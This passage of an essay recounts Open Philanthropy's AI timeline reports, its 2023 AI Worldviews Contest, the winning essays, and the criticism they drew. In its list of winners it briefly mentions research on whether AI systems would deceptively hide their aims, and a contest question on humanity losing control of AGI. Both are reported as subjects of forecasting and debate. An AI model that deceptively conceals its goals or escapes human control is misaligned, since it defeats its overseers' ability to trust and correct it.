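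Shah agreed that some communities had deferred a good deal to Open Philanthropy, but he thought this was more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because it had money. He saw just as much deference to Yudkowsky among Yudkowsky's admirers, and thought both groups underestimated their own deference. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had disagreed with parts of the reports at the time, found it a little awkward that they came from a large funder. He thought it mattered more that somebody had published detailed reasoning that others could dispute. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff had been earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs about AI from drifting towards what friends and funders like to hear.

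Kokotajlo provides the clearest case in this discussion of a report changing someone's mind. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced each input with the value he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. When Yudkowsky suggested that his intuition had come first, Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. Shah thought Davidson's later model of AI speeding up AI research had changed more minds than a better defence of the biological anchors would have.

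### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

Open Philanthropy also tried paying outsiders to change its views. The idea came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 Beckstead, who had earlier led Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, announced Future Fund prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work relevant to the fund's basic assumptions about AI. FTX then went bankrupt and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead told contestants they would probably never be paid and suggested they enter a contest Open Philanthropy was planning.

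That contest ran from 9 March to 31 May 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* (2023). Its in-house lawyer had said that the organisation planned to use the essays in its "future research and grantmaking", as Open Philanthropy told a prospective entrant that February. Each essay had to address one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
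- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The judges were its own staff, including some who worked on global health. It kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one person's beliefs, but published the range of their estimates, which was about 10% to 45% for the first probability and about 5% to 50% for the second. Two-thirds of an essay's mark depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

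These rules were unusually direct about the aim, but they made it hard to achieve. The organisation warned that it would find essays of more than 5,000 words, or about 17 pages by Muehlhauser's measure, harder to engage with. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had written that papers of under 100 pages seldom taught him much about strategy. Staff had used many times more space to develop the views that entrants were challenging.

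*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) named six winners from the contest's 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect either. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities might suddenly advance faster than its good behaviour. Among the other winners, David Wheaton put the chance that a system would, by default, deceptively hide its aims at under 1%, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe.

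Commenters on Open Philanthropy's announcement disputed several of its choices of winner. Some thought the essay on interest rates had proved only the obvious point that investors were not taking AGI seriously. One doubted even the link between AGI and interest rates, because investors who expected large profits or longer lives might save more. Another winner, Alex Bates, had combined many people's probabilities for each step towards disaster by averaging their odds in a way that favours low figures. One commenter said that an ordinary average would have given 9.7%. Another defended Bates's kind of average but thought he was wrong to treat people's answers at different steps as independent. Yudkowsky had accused Carlsmith of a similar error.

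Schukraft also announced a separate award of $75,000, larger than any prize in the contest, for the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022, soon after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

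That challenge looks weaker now in at least one respect. According to a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the tournament's superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Cotra forecast $1 billion for 2025, which was much closer to the actual cost.

Yudkowsky had suggested that superforecasters, like grantees, gave the funder the answers it wanted. The participant objected that forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have predicted faster progress, as its staff did. Yudkowsky cited the contest as a good example of an institution pretending to be daring. He said anyone could have predicted that all the money would go to people arguing for later dates and lower risk, and he suspected that superforecasters had also worked out which kind of disagreement the funder wanted. But he conceded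 that they might have delivered "an honest terrible report". The participant replied that someone could just as easily argue that the funder would want forecasters with more extreme views than its own, so that it looked moderate. The participant also thought Open Philanthropy would not have held the contest if FTX had not started one and then collapsed.

Schukraft had explained the pattern differently when the winners were announced. He wrote that the judges wanted the best challenges to their own view, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical of the risk than the judges were. But an essay arguing for a 90% risk would also have challenged the panel, whose highest estimate was about 50%. One reader's list of neglected work included Hobbhahn's critique of Cotra's model, which argued for earlier dates than the model did.

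Readers also asked what the judges now believed. Schukraft answered that the winning essays had not changed their views "a ton", but he did not give new probabilities or say which arguments had affected anyone. He had already warned that the judges rejected some of the winning essays' conclusions. One reader had been upset because they took the prizes as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried at the worst possible moment.

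Karnofsky's beliefs changed in the following years. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031, far earlier than he had expected in 2021. The top of his range for the risk had fallen from 90% to perhaps 50%. The contest winners had argued for a lower risk, but he did not credit the contest or any of the reports for either change.
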